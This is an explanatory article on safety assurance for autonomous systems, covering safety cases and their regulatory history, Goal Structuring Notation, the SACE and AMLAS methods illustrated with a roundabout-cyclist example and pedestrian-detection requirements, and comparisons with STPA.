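# Safety assurance of autonomous systems: methods from engineering, medicine, psychology, ethics and law

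## What does it mean to assure the safety of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is one that can make decisions free from direct human control, according to *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a University of York manual (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Driverless cars, software that recommends treatment for intensive care patients and robots that carry goods around a warehouse can all fit this definition. Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to show that such a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers developed most of its methods for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft, where trained people stay in charge and the surroundings are fairly well known.

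Autonomy comes in degrees. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) place systems to which people hand over both the decision and the action at the upper end, and advisory systems, where software does much of the deciding but a person carries out the recommendation, at the lower end. A driverless taxi belongs near the top and a clinical treatment adviser near the bottom. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, prefer to speak of levels of automation, because "autonomy" could suggest a machine that adapts its own goals. The York definition doesn't require that, so a car that chooses when to change lanes is autonomous even if people fix its destination and its rules.

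### Harm, risk and the demonstration of safety

In safety engineering, harm has traditionally meant injury to people and, secondarily, damage to property. Habli (2025) notes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that it now also includes psychological injury and environmental damage. A hazard is a state or event that could lead to harm, such as a system misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, which is Habli's example. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, in the simplest case by multiplying them. If a delivery robot hits someone once in 10,000 trips, and that person misses two days of work on average, the expected loss is 0.0002 working days per trip. A designer can lower this figure by making collisions rarer or gentler. Habli warns against treating such figures as fact, since they depend on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of training data or how people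 will actually use a product.

Engineers remove hazards where they can and otherwise reduce their likelihood or severity. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) assign that decision to the "risk owner" or duty holder, but they also want regulators and users to have a say in how much risk is tolerable. Because some risk nearly always remains, Habli defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk.

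Hawkins and colleagues explain "assure" as "ensure and demonstrate", and either can be missing. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official writing with British practice in mind, described well-managed installations whose paperwork failed to show how well they were run, and poor installations whose paperwork made conditions look better than they were. A clean test record doesn't demonstrate safety either. As Feakins and colleagues point out, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence for their safety. A test result covers only the conditions of the test, so someone still has to give a reason for expecting the same behaviour elsewhere.

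### The safety case

Developers usually present such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It contains the developer's claims about safety, the arguments that support those claims, and the evidence (test results, analyses or records) on which the arguments rest. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence" and lets the operator choose the format.

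Safety cases spread through British industry largely after disasters. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the adoption of safety cases to 1965, although *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Under the Act a nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition now requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case.

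The offshore oil and gas industry was late to adopt safety cases. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for the industry. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cullen thought a safety case should mainly assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Wilkinson gives an example of what Cullen probably had in mind. While preparing a safety case for a platform built in the 1970s, the operator discovered long runs of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

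Railways followed after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988. Most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, the government extended the approach to high-rise residential buildings. In England, the rules apply to buildings that have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. According to the official guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, the person or organisation with principal responsibility for the building must describe how fire, smoke or structural failure could endanger it, how likely each scenario is, and what they are doing about it.

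### From rules to goals

This history reflects a change in how regulators write rules. A prescriptive rule specifies a solution. Wilkinson quotes British regulations of 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested all its safety devices. A goal-setting rule states the result and leaves the means open, as in the Factories Act of 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory owner must work out which parts are dangerous and what counts as secure. Under a safety case regime, the owner must also set out the reasoning, and an independent regulator then challenges it.

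Prescription works best where the machine is familiar and the inspector knows what to look for. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that they would have done as much without active inspectors. Habli and colleagues argue that in fast-moving industries detailed rules risk lagging behind the technology, and that the people who build and run a system are better placed to work out how to make it safe. Sujan and colleagues add that compliance can turn into a bureaucratic exercise in which nobody properly understands the risks. Their review of six industries also found that the change from prescription to goals sometimes confused companies, particularly about when they had done everything "reasonably practicable" to control a risk.

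The two kinds of rule mix in practice. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts an offshore safety case, the operator's own description of its controls becomes binding and running the plant in any other way is an offence, so the operator has in effect written its own prescriptions. This arrangement is attractive for a driverless car or a clinical adviser because no regulator could yet write a complete list of rules for one. But it also depends heavily on the quality of the operator's argument, and critics dispute whether safety cases improve safety at all. The official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft intensified that dispute.

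### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a missing step is easy to overlook in long prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows the steps of the argument in a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context, drawn as a box with rounded ends, gives the scope within which a claim holds. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach the context.

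Here is a small argument for an invented warehouse robot, in five elements:

- Goal 1: The robot is acceptably safe when it carries goods in Warehouse A.
- Context 1, attached to Goal 1: Warehouse A has level, dry floors, and only trained staff walk there.
- Strategy 1, supporting Goal 1: Argue that the design controls each identified hazard.
- Goal 2, supporting Strategy 1: The robot stops before it touches a person who steps into its path.
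- Solution 1, supporting Goal 2: Report of stopping tests at full speed and full load.

A real case would have a goal like Goal 2 for every hazard, each with its own evidence. Even with this fragment, a reviewer can question the strategy (did the engineers find all the hazards?), the evidence (did the tests include a person stepping out from behind a shelf, or only one standing in the open?) and the context (what happens when a visitor comes in, or when somebody spills oil on the floor?). GSN also has symbols for assumptions and justifications, so the author could write "all credible hazards have been identified" beside Strategy 1 so that reviewers can challenge it. The notation makes an argument easier to read and dispute, but the Working Group are explicit that using it does not establish that the argument is true.

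### What autonomy changes

Driverless trains are an old technology. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites the Docklands Light Railway in London, where barriers keep people off the track and a signalling system controls the traffic. Such systems have good safety records. Their engineers could write down nearly everything the train might meet and how it should respond.

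Nobody can write that list for a city street. Road users differ in size, speed and ability, new kinds of vehicle appear, and people may behave differently once driverless cars are on the road. The system's purpose is also only partly defined. A person asked to drive from York to London settles many details without instruction, and McDermid and colleagues observe that with an autonomous system the machine has to settle them instead. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is written in the specification its builders receive. In the warehouse argument, the gap would appear as a list of hazards that nobody could call complete and a context that kept changing after the engineers had described it.

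Machine learning lets developers train a component to behave in ways that nobody could have written as rules, but it replaces the difficulty of specifying the right behaviour with the difficulty of showing that the learned behaviour is right. Burton and colleagues give the example of a learned component that might assign an 83% probability to part of a video frame containing a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might give the same object a 26% probability of being a person and a 67% probability of being a road sign. The process that produced these numbers is hard to decipher, so an engineer who sees the error may be unable to find its cause or predict where it will recur.

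Established standards do not fully cover this kind of error. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning equipment. But a camera and computer can work exactly as built and still mistake a pedestrian for a sign. The car industry has a separate approach, "safety of the intended functionality", for harm that a system can cause without malfunctioning.

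An autonomous system may also have no human to catch such errors. The driver of an ordinary car is a safety measure because they can notice when a driver-assistance function fails, switch it off and steer. Without a driver, the hardware must be more reliable, because nobody can step in when it breaks. The designers must also decide in advance what the car should do in every situation, including those with no completely safe action. Some systems still rely on a person. At Level 3 of the engineering body SAE's driving automation scale, the car drives itself under limited conditions and a human must be ready to take over; at Level 4, the system has its own fallback. A clinician who uses a treatment adviser likewise keeps the final decision. But watching a machine is different from doing the work, and Habli and colleagues note that staff may not feel safe to disagree with it.

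Developers can reduce all of these difficulties. They can restrict the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to act autonomously) to certain stretches of motorway in good weather or to a few carefully mapped districts. They can also give learned components narrow tasks and check their output against other sensors. But a car with a restricted domain is less useful, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate equipment adds considerably to the cost.

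Engineering methods can show that a system meets a requirement, but they cannot supply every requirement or settle how much risk is acceptable. SACE, for instance, relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere. Clinicians must determine what good care is for a particular patient and whether following the system's advice would provide it. Engineers can penalise a sepsis adviser in training for recommending a drug that raises blood pressure only if clinicians have told them for which patients that is dangerous. Psychologists must determine whether a person monitoring a machine will notice its mistake and act on it in time. Ethicists must consider who may be exposed to risk for whose benefit. This question arises even when a car keeps closer to a small vehicle than to a truck, which *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* points out protects the car's occupants at the expense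 of the people in the smaller vehicle. The law must settle who has a duty to prevent harm and who must compensate the victim when the harm results from a decision no human made.

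## How is a safety case for a whole autonomous system built?

SACE is a method for building the safety case of a complete autonomous system, such as a car. Its developers at York published the first issue in July 2022 and version 1.1 in July 2026. In each of its eight stages, engineers carry out an analysis, write up the results and use them to fill in an argument pattern, a reusable safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the developer already has a process for conventional hazards such as worn brakes, so SACE adds only the work that autonomy makes new or much harder.

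### The top-level argument

The top-level claim of the safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The developer splits this into one claim that the system is safe inside its operating context and another that it remains safe outside it. The second claim is necessary because a car can leave its context without anyone intending it to, for example when a flash flood covers the road.

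The operating context consists of the operating domain, the tasks the system performs autonomously, and the scenarios it may meet while performing them. To show that the system is safe in this context, the developer lists the hazardous scenarios, in which an operating situation combined with a decision by the system could lead to harm. The developer then writes a safe operating concept, a set of rules for the behaviour of the whole system. If the rules deal with every hazardous scenario and the system follows them, it is safe within its operating context.

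To show that the system follows the rules, the developer argues tier by tier down through the design. The top tier is the whole car, the next is its sensing, control and actuation subsystems, and the software that detects objects is further down. At each tier, the developer claims that the design meets every safety requirement and has not itself introduced unacceptable failures. The developer can support the first claim with direct evidence such as test results, by repeating the whole argument one tier lower, or with both. SACE covers the design down to the subsystems, and a companion method, AMLAS, covers learned components.

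| Stage | Main documents | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Operational domain model, autonomous capabilities, operating scenarios, validation reports | The context correctly defines where the system can operate safely |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Decision analysis, list of hazardous scenarios, validation report | The list of hazardous scenarios is complete |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules of behaviour, justification report | Keeping the rules sufficiently reduces the risk of every hazardous scenario |
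| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each tier, justification report | Each tier's requirements preserve the intent of those above |
| 5. Design | Design for each tier, development log, justification, review | The design allows the system to meet its requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Safety analysis report, new requirements, revised design justification | The developer has found and managed the failures that the design makes possible |
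| 7. Operation outside the context | Reports on the boundary and on transitions across it, minimum risk strategy | The system remains sufficiently safe outside its context |
| 8. Verification | Strategy, plan, log, results | The system satisfies each safety requirement |

The order is only approximate, because a discovery at one stage often sends engineers back to an earlier one.

### A roundabout and a cyclist

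One of SACE's examples is a car turning right at a roundabout. We assume the car is in Britain, where drivers entering give way to traffic from their right. SACE's version ends at the hazardous scenario, so the later rules, figures and tests are illustrative.

In Stage 1, the engineers describe the context. Suppose the car drives itself on urban roads, in daylight, in dry weather or moderate rain. The description must cover roundabouts and the people who use them, but it is hard to know how much detail to include. Listing just "people" would hide differences between children and adults that matter for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, yet nobody can analyse every combination of every object's attributes. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, recommend starting with a coarse description and adding detail when a design decision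 or a safety analysis shows that it matters. Their domain model for a robot might begin with "moisture", because the engineers can't tell whether the problem will be a wet lens or a wet floor until they have chosen a camera and tyres. For the car, "other road users" may be enough to start with.

In Stage 2, the engineers break each scenario into steps and mark the points where the system must choose. At the entry to the roundabout, the car can enter or stop and wait. They consider each option under every combination of what is really there and what the car's software represents as being there (the "belief state" in SACE).

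| Is a cyclist to the right? | Belief state | If the car enters | If the car waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cyclist | Possible collision with the cyclist | Safe |
| Yes | No cyclist | Possible collision with the cyclist | Safe, by luck |
| No | Cyclist | Safe, by luck | Possible rear-end collision |
| No | No cyclist | Safe | Possible rear-end collision |

The first row shows that better perception could not remove every hazard, because the car might detect the cyclist and enter anyway. The engineers also rate how severe each outcome would be. A collision that would kill a cyclist might cause only minor injuries to the occupants of another car, which is a good reason to list cyclists separately in the description of the domain. Ice could make a collision between cars worse by letting the struck car slide into a fixed object.

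The engineers can now write the hazardous scenario in SACE's three-part form:

- Operating scenario: the car approaches a roundabout.
- Environment state: a cyclist is on the roundabout, to the car's right.
- Decision: the car enters.

The form leaves out the belief state because a false belief is only one possible cause of entering in front of the cyclist, which is dangerous whatever the cause.

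Stage 3 produces the rules. They must describe behaviour visible from outside the car; requirements for cameras and brakes come later. One rule could be: "When a cyclist on the roundabout could reach the car's path within four seconds, the car shall not enter." The four seconds must cover the time the car needs to get clear, plus a margin. A second rule would have to limit unnecessary stops, because a car that never entered a roundabout would satisfy the first rule.

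The safe operating concept may also define a reduced operating domain, a smaller domain that applies under certain conditions, often after a fault. Osborne and Hawkins took the idea from earlier work on vehicle faults and extended it to changes in the environment. In SACE's example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed to a safe place, using its short-range ones.

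Low speed would not be enough at the roundabout. Suppose the car's remaining sensors can detect objects only within 15 metres. A cyclist at 25 km/h covers that distance in about two seconds, so the car cannot apply the four-second rule however slowly it drives. The reduced domain must therefore exclude roundabouts, and the car must either take a route without them or pull over before the next one.

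### From rules to design

In Stage 4, the engineers turn the rules into requirements for parts of the car. At 25 km/h the cyclist travels about 28 metres in four seconds. If the perception subsystem takes half a second to report what it has detected, the cyclist covers another 3.5 metres. So the requirement might be: "The perception subsystem shall detect any cyclist on the roundabout within 32 metres to the right, and report their position and speed within half a second."

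This figure depends on the assumed speed. A cyclist riding at 36 km/h would cover 45 metres in the same four and a half seconds, and the car would enter too late to leave the intended gap. The developer must either show that cyclists don't ride that fast on these roundabouts or demand a longer detection range. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to document and validate such assumptions. They also want developers to explain why meeting the lower-level requirement would satisfy the rule above it, since a database link between the two is little evidence that it would.

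In Stage 5, the engineers produce a design and justify their main decisions. Following SACE, they consider robustness, which means coping with conditions that nobody specifically foresaw, and fault tolerance, which means continuing to work after a foreseen fault. Both usually require duplicate equipment, but two identical cameras facing a low sun will fail together, which is less likely with a camera and a radar. The engineers could also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the car's behaviour during operation and could block entry whenever the radar detects something approaching from the right. The monitor's limits are difficult to set, because if it reacts to every stray reflection, the car will make the unexpected stops that the second rule was meant to prevent.

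A design can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that they don't cover. In Stage 6, engineers look for such failures. One technique is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies a list of guidewords to each part of the design. For the perception subsystem, "less" could mean that it detects fewer cyclists than are present, and "other than" that it classifies a cyclist as a signpost. Hawkins and colleagues suggest more guidewords for autonomous systems, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second would cover an estimate of a cyclist's speed that is plausible but too low. Molloy and McDermid (2022) also propose an adapted safety analysis in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, because they find established methods poorly suited to machine learning and to the sensors of autonomous systems.

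Under "less", the team might notice that a van on the roundabout could hide the cyclist from every sensor. Another camera on the car would not help much, so they could add a rule that the car waits whenever it cannot see the full 32 metres. If they change the design instead, they have to repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced a new failure. Engineers are also likely to discover at this stage the sensor faults that call for a reduced operating domain.

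### Outside the operating domain

Stage 7 covers the other half of the top-level argument. Suppose the rain becomes heavier than the operating domain allows just as the car reaches the roundabout. The car must first recognise that it has left the domain. In one of SACE's examples, a car relies on the fast setting of its automatic wipers instead of measuring the rain directly. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to that setting before the rain reaches the domain's limit. The engineers must check for late recognition, false alarms and rapid switching back and forth when conditions stay near the limit.

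They also model the possible transitions between four states: autonomous or not, and inside the domain or outside it. Some transitions should never occur, such as starting to drive autonomously when already outside the domain. For the rest, the developer needs a minimum risk strategy. If the car has not yet reached the give-way line, it can pull over. If it is already on the roundabout, it should take the next exit first, because stopping on the roundabout could put it in the cyclist's path.

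Handing control to a person would be a poor strategy here. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over. They also point out that the engineers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while the occupants and other road users bear it. They say the developer should therefore record and communicate the basis for the decision.

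### Verification and the 2026 revision

In Stage 8, the developer collects evidence that the system satisfies its requirements, through testing, mathematical proof or both. For the roundabout, a team could move a dummy cyclist around a test track at different speeds, in bright sun and in rain, sometimes behind a van. The perception subsystem passes if it detects every visible dummy within the required distance and time, and the car passes if it never enters the roundabout when the rules forbid it. The team should also run the test without a cyclist and count the unnecessary stops. Simulation can add combinations that are rare or too dangerous to stage, if the developer can justify treating the simulated sensors and cyclists as realistic.

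Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern this stage. In the first issue, one verification log contained the planned tests, the reasons for them and the support for most of the claims about them. The new version separates the plan, which sets out the tests and explains why they are sufficient, from the log, which records what the team did, when, who did it and how they fixed any problems. A reviewer can compare the two to see whether the team dropped or altered a test. The argument pattern now also includes a claim that the team carried out the testing or proof in a trustworthy way. The other revisions are minor.

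### Decisions, components and control actions

Older hazard analysis methods concentrate on failures. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the ways each component can fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) associates these methods with systems designed to precise specifications, with components that behave predictably.

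The car could hit the cyclist by choosing too small a gap, even if no component failed in this sense. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that a system's independent decisions can create hazards, or causes of hazards, that an equivalent human-controlled system would not have, for example because the machine lacks a person's understanding of the world. In SACE, engineers therefore analyse the decisions first and the components later. McDermid and colleagues describe the first five stages as largely "top down" and the sixth as "bottom up". Engineers need both, because analysing decisions will not reveal that a particular camera performs badly in low sun.

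System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, also covers causes of accidents other than broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Finally, they write loss scenarios that explain how these unsafe actions could come about. One hazard in the handbook is a vehicle that fails to keep a safe distance from obstacles (reproduced in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025).

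The control action to examine at the roundabout is the planning software's command to enter. The command is unsafe if the software gives it when the cyclist is close, or gives it a second late, after a safe gap has closed. Withdrawing the command too soon could be just as bad, since the car might stop across the cyclist's path. SACE's table of options covers the first case directly, but engineers could miss the other two unless they treated the timing of the entry as a further decision. STPA has engineers check timing routinely, and its control structure can include people, such as a remote operator who tells the car to proceed. SACE's advantage is that it ties each hazardous scenario to a written description of the operating domain, so a reviewer can check the list of scenarios against that description.

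The two methods are compatible. Hawkins and colleagues name STPA as one of the techniques engineers could use to analyse operation outside the domain. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to a robot that works alongside people and to a mobile robot, arguing that current safety methods struggle with the complexity of such machines.

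Both methods can produce very long lists, and language models may be able to help with them. In a test reported in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, a model generated 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and 49 of them were rated correct and useful. But the brakes are the handbook's own example, so the analysis may have been in the model's training data. The score also doesn't measure how many important scenarios the model missed, which matters more for a safety case.

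### SACE in use

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes one application of SACE, to a robotic glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which robot arms would handle radioactive samples. The cabinet and arms were real, but the AI that would control them was hypothetical. The team had completed the first two stages and begun the third, and estimated that the whole project was about 40% complete. In one hazardous scenario, the arm continues along its path when its own mounting frame is in the way, which could breach the cabinet's containment. The team therefore derived a rule that the arm must keep a safe distance from the frame.

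Mulvana and colleagues expect a first use of SACE to roughly double the time an organisation spends on safety assurance. They limited their own study to four of the robot's tasks because describing every scenario would have taken too long. The robot works in a sealed box where the operator controls the light, pressure and humidity, and a city street would involve many more scenarios.

They also couldn't find guidance on how to confirm that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they had to rely on peer review. Version 1.1 suggests independent review and simulation, but neither can establish that a list of conditions is complete. The team also concluded that SACE cannot be applied once the hardware has been chosen, although they thought few nuclear systems would be designed from scratch. But the analysis did show them that simple pre-programmed behaviour could replace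 many of the autonomous decisions, which would remove some hazards.

The study is useful evidence about how much effort SACE takes, but weak evidence about whether it makes systems safer, because the study was incomplete and two of its authors had helped to write SACE. The first issue of SACE promised case studies in several fields within months, and version 1.1 still describes them as planned. SACE's main ideas do appear elsewhere. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents a seven-step method called SACRED that also uses an operational domain model and a safe operating concept. In SACRED the concept comes last and brings together the results of the earlier steps, whereas in SACE engineers need it by the third stage to derive requirements.

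### What SACE leaves out

Engineers using SACE must consider operation and maintenance while they design the system, but the method does not cover how to manage safety once the car is on the road. It is also written for one system at a time, so an analysis of the roundabout can include other driverless cars as traffic, but SACE does not address the additional risks of a fleet whose cars coordinate their movements.

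The developer must also define "sufficiently safe" by the third stage, after weighing legal and ethical considerations. At the roundabout, someone must decide whether a four-second gap is enough. A longer gap would protect the cyclist better, but the car would also stop more often when the drivers behind expect it to go.

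## How is a machine-learned component shown to be safe enough for its task?

At the roundabout, the car's perception subsystem had to detect any cyclist within 32 metres to the right and report their position and speed within half a second. If a trained neural network detects the cyclists, engineers can't check it against this requirement by reading its code, because nobody wrote rules for recognising a cyclist. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building the safety case of such a component. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and finish learning before they go into use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published applications to a satellite that detects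 wildfires, a sepsis treatment adviser and an emergency-braking system for cars (SMIRK).

### The six stages of AMLAS

As in SACE, developers carry out the work of each stage and use the results to fill in an argument pattern.

| Stage | What the developers produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system safety requirements that apply to the component | The component satisfies these requirements in its stated environment |
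| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, checked by expert review or simulation | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log, internal test results | The type of model, its settings and the training process suit the requirements |
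| 5. Verification | Independent test results or proofs | The model satisfies each requirement on inputs that its developers never saw |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests, a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still satisfies its requirements inside the system, which can cope with its errors |

The Stage 1 requirement does not mention machine learning. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. In Stage 2 the developers turn this into measurable requirements for the model, such as an accuracy of at least 93% and a position error of no more than five pixels. They also set robustness requirements, such as recognising people in any pose and in all the lighting conditions of the operating domain. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough, because some errors are more dangerous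 than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph.

The argument assumes that the system-level analysis produced the right requirements. If the people who analysed the roundabout forgot about cyclists, the car could still be dangerous even with a sound AMLAS safety case.

A model can pass its tests in Stage 5 for the wrong reason. For example, it might have learned to associate pedestrians with the stripes of a crossing, and then fail where the paint has worn away. Evidence about how the team collected the data and trained the model gives some protection against this. Developers can also use mathematical proof in Stage 5, although proofs about neural networks often cover only tiny changes to individual images.

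A machine-learned component is harder to fix than ordinary software, where a programmer can often find the faulty line. If a model performs badly in bright sunlight, the developers may have to go back to Stage 3, collect more sunlit images and retrain it.

### From braking distance to a miss rate

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, show how to turn a rule for a car into a requirement for a detector. The rule is that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is using it. The researchers assume a maximum speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h each second on a damp road. The car must decide whether to stop when it is 50 metres away.

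The range a detector needs is the distance the car travels before and during braking, or *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the time for detecting and deciding, and *a* the deceleration. At 60 km/h the car travels 16.7 metres per second, and at the deceleration Gauerhof and colleagues assume, it stops in three seconds and 25 metres. They give the comfortable stopping distance as about 50 metres. The other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide, during which a camera taking 30 frames a second supplies 45 images.

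These numbers are sensitive to the assumed speed and deceleration. At 80 km/h the required range rises to about 78 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If passengers will tolerate only half the assumed deceleration, a car at 60 km/h needs 50 metres to brake and 75 metres in total.

Gauerhof and colleagues also require that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame out of five. They allow a miss because the car's computer may not identify every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each frame, independently. The probability of two or more misses in five frames is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. If the developer wants at most 1% of five-frame sequences to break the rule, *p* can be as high as 3.3%.

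In practice the frames are not independent, because little changes from one to the next. A car at 60 km/h moves 56 centimetres in the thirtieth of a second between frames, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres. If the detector misses a person in a dark coat against a dark shopfront in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Data from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) show how large this effect can be. The paper's detector missed about 0.14% of simulated pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about three of the roughly 152,000 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses, but 201 did, even though the frames were a tenth of a second apart.

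Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that cannot achieve 80% accuracy in every frame, so the system takes the majority result over several frames. With five independent frames, each 80% accurate, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but voting gains almost nothing if the frames tend to be wrong together. Developers therefore need to measure errors over whole sequences, including the longest run of misses. At 60 km/h, a vehicle travels 11 of the 25 metres available for detecting and deciding during a run of 20 missed frames.

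### What the data must contain

The training data partly replace a written specification, since a model learns what a pedestrian is from examples. AMLAS has four criteria for the training data.

Relevance means that the data match the setting in which the system will work. Gauerhof and colleagues want images of British crossings, taken from the height of the car's camera and with a similar sensor. Pictures from a drone would be irrelevant even if they showed many pedestrians.

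Completeness means that the data cover the variation in the operating domain. This quickly becomes difficult. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a system must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The developers will probably have no picture of some combinations, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They must find such gaps and explain why each is acceptable. Some gaps are unavoidable because the data would be too dangerous to collect, such as pictures of a child running in front of a fast car. Simulated images can fill these gaps, on the same condition as simulated tests in SACE.

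Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contains. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from men, although hospitals would use it for women too. Accuracy concerns whether the labels are correct. They also cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of by majority vote, with no change to the model.

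These requirements can easily be too vague to test. Gauerhof and colleagues ask for a "sufficient range" of distances from the crossing. When Borg and colleagues adapted the list, they removed the word "sufficient" and specified all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

The developers divide the data into three sets. They train and tune the model on the development data and check it on the internal test data. A separate team holds the verification data and uses them only once the developers consider the model ready for release. The developers must not see this third set because they could, even unintentionally, produce a model that handles those images but fails on similar ones. For example, a developer who knew that the set contained a cyclist partly hidden by a lamp post could add similar pictures until the model passed, but the model might still miss a cyclist behind a bus shelter. The verification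 team, unlike the developers, tries to break the model, so its data should include awkward combinations that are rare in normal driving, such as fog and ice with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

Each failed verification reduces this secrecy. If the team reports which images caused the failure, the developers can train the component to handle those images, so the next round needs at least some new data.

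### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues developed it in a two-year Swedish project with industrial partners and published the software, the data and the complete safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by outsiders, although its authors gave them a workshop. They deliberately chose an easy operating domain, a single-lane country road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line.

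The radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, or about 78 metres at top speed, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network trained to draw a box around any pedestrian. If the network draws one, a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. Simple rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

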